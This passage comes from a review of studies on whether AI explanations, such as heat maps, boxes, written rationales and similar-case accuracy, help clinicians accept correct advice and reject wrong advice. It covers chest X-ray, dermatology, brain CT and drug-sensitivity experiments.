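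The accuracy of the advice explains part of the pattern. Every significant gain in the table comes from a study where the explained advice was right at least 80% of the time. When advice is that accurate, anything that makes clinicians agree with it more often will usually raise their score.

The type of explanation probably matters too. An arrow or an outline around a named feature shows a doctor something she can check in the image. A ranking of inputs in a sepsis model shows her that blood pressure counted heavily, but she can't use that to judge whether the recommended dose is right. This would explain why the intensive-care study found so little effect, although that study also differed in task, drugs and outcome measure. But the heat maps tested by Solomon and colleagues also pointed to a place in the image, and they did not help.

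Studies disagree on how expertise affects the benefit of explanations. Arrows helped non-radiologists most, and the insulin explanations helped junior clinicians. In the 2024 skin study, people with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more, and those who rarely used it tended to do worse with explanations than with plain AI. Perhaps this is because an arrow takes no special knowledge to use, while "thick branching lines" helps only someone who knows what the lines mean. The 2025 study found no link with experience, but it measured experience as years in dermatology, whereas the 2024 study asked how people used dermoscopy.

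None of these studies measured what happened to patients. The participants worked on past or published cases and knew that no treatment depended on their answers. A hospital in Shanghai has used the insulin software since December 2022, but the experiment scored doses against specialists' choices and did not track patients' blood sugar. The skin studies used only lesions that a doctor had already thought worth a biopsy, and half of them were melanomas. Most lesions in a clinic are harmless, so an explanation that made doctors slightly more likely to accept a melanoma diagnosis could lead to many more unnecessary operations than these scores suggest.

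## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Regulators want clinicians to override the software when its advice is wrong. Getting clinicians to agree more often with mostly correct advice doesn't help them do this. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give clinicians some wrong advice and compare those who see an explanation with those who don't.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, found 34 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected decision-making, and 23 reported a benefit. Only six studies explicitly measured safety: two found a benefit, two found harm, one found mixed results and one found no effect.

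### Heat maps beside a biased model

The best-known test, published in *JAMA* in 2023 by a University of Michigan team, used a systematically biased model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to *The Hospitalist*, the researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

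Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination results, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were for every patient. MDedge reports that the clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73%. The next six cases came with predictions from either a standard model or a biased one, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

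Healthcare Dive gives the changes from the 73% baseline, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.0 |

Heat maps reduced the biased model's 11.3-point loss by 2.3 points, about a fifth, and even that reduction could be due to chance. Without heat maps, the harm from one case with the biased model was about equal to the benefit from four cases with the standard model. With heat maps, it was about equal to the benefit from two.

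Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. This is hard when the explanation is a coloured patch, because the clinician has to know that the patch marks what influenced the model, work out what the model responded to there, and then decide whether that was a good reason. The map may also fail to show the problem, as the tests on tubes and wires by Saporta and colleagues suggest.

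AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar but much smaller Italian study, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations alone, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers concluded that radiologists follow wrong advice more often than people in the field may like to admit.

### A box on the X-ray or a typical example

A randomised trial published in 2024 varied both the type of explanation and whether the advice was right. In the trial, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supported the suggested diagnosis, which the researchers call a local explanation. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's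 own, which is called a global or prototype explanation. Radiologists on the research team prepared both types by hand.

| Physicians' accuracy | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box's 7.5-point advantage when the advice was right was statistically significant. Its 2.5-point disadvantage when the advice was wrong was not significant, but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

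Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). When the advice named it, physicians got the diagnosis right in 297 of 313 readings (95%). When the advice wrongly said pneumonia, they got it right in 26 of 115 (23%). Physicians had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, so they all had a chance to find the pneumothorax themselves. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how many would have missed it anyway. It also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either explanation format was better than no explanation.

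The researchers also measured how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice, which they call "simple trust" and describe as reliance without verification. Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. A box saves time because it shows the physician where to look, but a physician who looks only there may miss disease elsewhere. The physicians don't seem to have noticed these effects, since their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two formats.

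The effect of the box also depended on the confidence score beside it. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the tool showed high confidence, and radiologists only if it showed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists find a box especially persuasive when the score is high, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a tool that shows a low score and offers only a typical example.

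### Written explanations and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports two experiments on skin disease that provide the most detailed comparison of explanation formats under right and wrong advice. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026. DHInsights' report on the published paper, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures as the preprint.

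In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten of them. Each person saw the AI's prediction with one of four additions: a confidence score, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images that had the same label, or a written explanation of the prediction from GPT-4V, a separate model that reads images and text.

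Half the groups judged each photograph first without the AI and then again with it. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed from the first answer to the second.

| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

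Each format that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. In every row, the loss was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad should have increased the gain without a matching increase in the loss. These explanations seem only to have made people follow the AI more.

The last column follows from the first two. If g is the gain when the AI is right, h is the loss when it is wrong, and p is the share of predictions that are right, then

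net change = p·g − (1 − p)·h

The average for written explanations is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12, or about 7.7 points, compared with (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6)/12, or about 4.7 points, for the bare prediction. Written explanations therefore produced the best average even though they misled people most.

If the gains and losses stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would beat the bare prediction whenever

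(13.4 − 8.6)p > (21.1 − 14.6)(1 − p)

which means p above 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. But at 58%, people would do better with no AI at all. Written explanations start to improve on unaided judgment at an AI accuracy of about 61%, and bare predictions at about 63%. By average accuracy alone, then, the bare prediction is never the best choice. Below 61% people should ignore the AI, and above 61% they should have the most persuasive format available.

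There is good reason not to choose a format by average accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. If the AI were right on 83.3% of 1,000 photographs, written explanations would add about 40 correct answers where it was right and lose about 11 where it was wrong, compared with bare predictions. Bare predictions are the better choice for anyone who considers each of those 11 mistakes more than about four times as bad as each of the 40 that explanations would prevent. A mistake could be that bad if, for example, it persuaded someone with a melanoma not to see a doctor.

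The calculation also assumes that people would keep trusting an AI that was often wrong, which they probably wouldn't if they found out. The differences between formats are uncertain. In the statistical model, written explanations did 4.8 points more harm than bare predictions, with a range of 0.3 to 9.3, but the overall differences between formats were not significant.

Xu and colleagues say the written explanations persuaded people because they seldom described signs of disease that were absent, but often cited criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case the AI called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma and cited its mismatched halves. The halves did differ, and irregular shape is a recognised warning sign, so a lay reader had no obvious reason to object.

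Three dermatologists rated the quality of all the explanations. When the AI was right, people who saw poor written explanations did significantly better than people who saw poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, so even poor text persuaded them. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an account from MIT, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

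### Physicians who had little to lose

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the help of a list of 445 diseases. The four formats were the same as in the first experiment. The AI was correct about 79% of the time on average.

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by 21.5 points. When its prediction was wrong, their accuracy changed by at most about 2 points in any format, which was not significant. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes expertise as a firewall against persuasive errors.

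The experiment doesn't justify that description, because the physicians were right about only 11.5% of the photographs to begin with. Even if they followed every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy could fall by only about 11 points on average. Lay people were right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could fall much further.

Accuracy also doesn't capture much of the overreliance in a task like this. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, but a physician thinks it is psoriasis, and she changes her answer to ringworm after the AI suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her score stays the same because both answers are wrong. A better measure is how often physicians switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

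The researchers also measured deference another way. They called participants deferential if they were right only on photographs where the AI was right. But a physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would get two or three photographs all wrong about 70% to 80% of the time without looking at the AI. The label therefore covers both physicians who followed the AI and physicians who didn't know the answer.

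This also weakens the comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task. More of the students were deferential, which the researchers take as a sign that experience protects against wrong advice. That may well be true, but students who knew less dermatology would also be more likely to be labelled deferential simply because they didn't know the answer. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others, among lay people). Part of that gap arises because better judges are more likely to get at least one of the cases the AI got wrong right, and so avoid the label.

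Written explanations helped physicians least on average, raising accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the prediction alone. The averages are consistent with Zewe's report that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but the 8.1-point difference could be due to chance. Its uncertainty range runs from written explanations being 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better.

More encouragingly, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This benefit held even when the AI was wrong, while the other formats made the match worse. A doctor who can tell when she is likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist, which may be more useful than a few points of accuracy on photographs she can't identify.

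### When clinicians reject advice that is right

A doctor who rejects all advice will reject all the wrong advice, so how often doctors reject wrong advice means little unless we also know how often they reject correct advice. A study of brain scans measured both.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants from ten countries looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, in random order: without AI, with a plain prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty participants were radiologists, and the other 75 were non-radiologist physicians and trainees. The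 AI was right in 80% of cases. Gaube also led the experiment with arrows on chest X-rays.

Rejecting correct advice hurt performance more than following wrong advice did. It was also associated with high uncertainty, so participants seem to have dismissed the AI most often on the difficult scans where it could have helped them. Annotations reduced these rejections, particularly on harder scans that showed bleeding.

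Part of the imbalance may come from the mix of right and wrong advice. With 50 scans and an AI that is right 80% of the time, a participant gets right advice 40 times and wrong advice 10 times. If she rejects 10% of the right advice and follows 30% of the wrong advice, she makes four mistakes from underreliance and three from overreliance, even though she is three times as likely to follow a given piece of wrong advice as to reject a given piece of right advice. If the AI were right only half the time, the same rates would lead to three times as many mistakes from overreliance as from underreliance.

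Yesil's main reported benefit was 84% higher odds of a correct diagnosis with correct, annotated advice than with no AI (odds ratio 1.84). This figure doesn't compare annotated advice with plain advice. It also covers only correct advice, so it can't show whether annotations helped anyone catch a mistake. Reading the scans with correct, annotated advice was not significantly faster than reading them without AI.

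*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) also found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. But a radiologist and a model working from the same X-ray are partly using the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

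This makes it risky for a hospital to tell clinicians to trust the AI less. Doing so would probably prevent some errors like the missed pneumothoraces in the chest X-ray trial, but it could also lead clinicians to miss more bleeds like those the brain-scan participants dismissed.

### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Clinicians might learn to reject a bad system if they saw the results of its advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 people who had reported on a survey platform that they worked as doctors. The participants saw no explanations, so the experiments test whether seeing outcomes is enough.

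Each participant treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a drug and the other half barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the participant chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, participants rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

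In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Barely sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
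| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The participants followed the labels and still believed in them after 60 patients. Only the first experiment measured participants' views of AI. In that experiment, those who considered the AI more reliable, or who had a more positive attitude to AI, did not follow the labels significantly more.

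Participants' own treatment choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, the average participant withheld the drug from only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, too few to show how that group does without it. Comparing treated patients was also unreliable, because with about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in recovery rates. It was therefore not unreasonable for a doctor to keep some faith in the labels.

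That defence doesn't work for the useless drug. The average participant treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and both groups recovered at the same rate. A rating of 67.6 is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many participants may have counted the recoveries after treatment and ignored the recoveries without it.

Vinas and colleagues note that deferring to a classification may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. In practice, she would have the patient's history, other treatments to choose from and some idea of how the disease normally progresses. But learning would be harder in one way, because she would rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, each right after her decision. An auditor with a table of recovery rates by label and treatment would see the problem at once.

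### Deciding before seeing the AI

One remedy, recommended by Xu and colleagues, is to have clinicians commit to a diagnosis before the software shows its own. The dermatology experiments tested this by varying the order. Some participants decided alone before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice first and then reconsidered each photograph with it hidden.

Whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's advice made almost no difference to their final accuracy. The difference was about 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2 among physicians, both well within chance. The case for deciding first therefore depends on whether it reduces deference to the AI. Seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those given written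 explanations. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so that rise amounts to three or four people.

This evidence is much weaker than the recommendation suggests. But it does expose a gap in the claim that physicians resist wrong advice, because that claim comes from the groups who had formed their own judgment before seeing the advice. If software displays its answer as soon as the image opens, physicians would see the advice before forming a judgment.

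However, Cabitza (2023) found that showing the AI first was associated with higher diagnostic accuracy than having people decide first. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals made their own decisions before seeing AI advice, which raised their accuracy by only 2 points. The study covered six kinds of task, including knee MRI, heart recordings and endoscopy. Participants relied on the AI appropriately well under half the time, and wrongly rejecting the advice was a bigger problem than wrongly following it. People may well be slow to give up a diagnosis they have already typed, but the study didn't test showing the AI first, so it can't show that deciding first caused the rejections.

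If committing first makes doctors more independent in general, they will reject some right advice as well as some wrong advice. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right compared with the doctor. More independence would probably harm the performance of the primary care physicians, who were right 11.5% of the time alone. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author of the dermatology paper, wants AI to fill in what users miss. Zewe describes a version that might do this, in which the user offers a hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The dermatology experiments didn't test that version, and the GPT-4 radiology experiment gives reason for caution, because radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses often followed the first one when it was wrong.

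### Showing the AI's record on similar cases

Another approach is to show the doctor how reliable the AI's advice is for this kind of patient, instead of giving reasons for the advice. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports a controlled study of 272 participants, who may not have been clinicians, that compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The participants did not report understanding the system any better.

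The simplest version of such a record is

local accuracy = (right predictions among the k most similar past cases) / k

The improvement could be large for the pneumothorax model that depends on chest drains, which finds 85% of pneumothoraces overall. A doctor who knows that figure, and sees a low score for a breathless patient without a drain, will probably be reassured. If the screen instead shows that the model found only 5 of 20 pneumothoraces in similar patients, she won't be. She can use that information without knowing anything about drains or representations.

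Overall accuracy can hide this failure, so the display needs to show the doctor missed cases separately. Suppose the software finds 200 similar past X-rays, none with a drain, and 20 of them show a pneumothorax. If the model found 5 of the 20 and correctly cleared the other 180 X-rays, its accuracy on this set is 185/200, or 92.5%, even though it missed 15 of the 20 pneumothoraces.

The software also has to choose the right cases, and a search by distance between representations may match patients by body build instead of by whether they have drains. A rare presentation may have only a handful of past cases, too few for a reliable figure. A hospital with good records can check for these problems more easily than it can check whether an explanation is faithful, because every past case has a known outcome.

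A general warning is much easier to provide. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warnings reduced the influence of that bias, but the task was fictitious, as in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues. A warning that applies to every patient also doesn't help a doctor identify which advice to reject, so in a clinic it might mainly add to underreliance.

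A doctor who correctly doubts the AI may still have a legal reason to follow it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for Axios on 23 November that, according to researchers, these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If courts treat a rejected recommendation as evidence against the doctor, overriding the software carries a legal risk that a better explanation would not remove.
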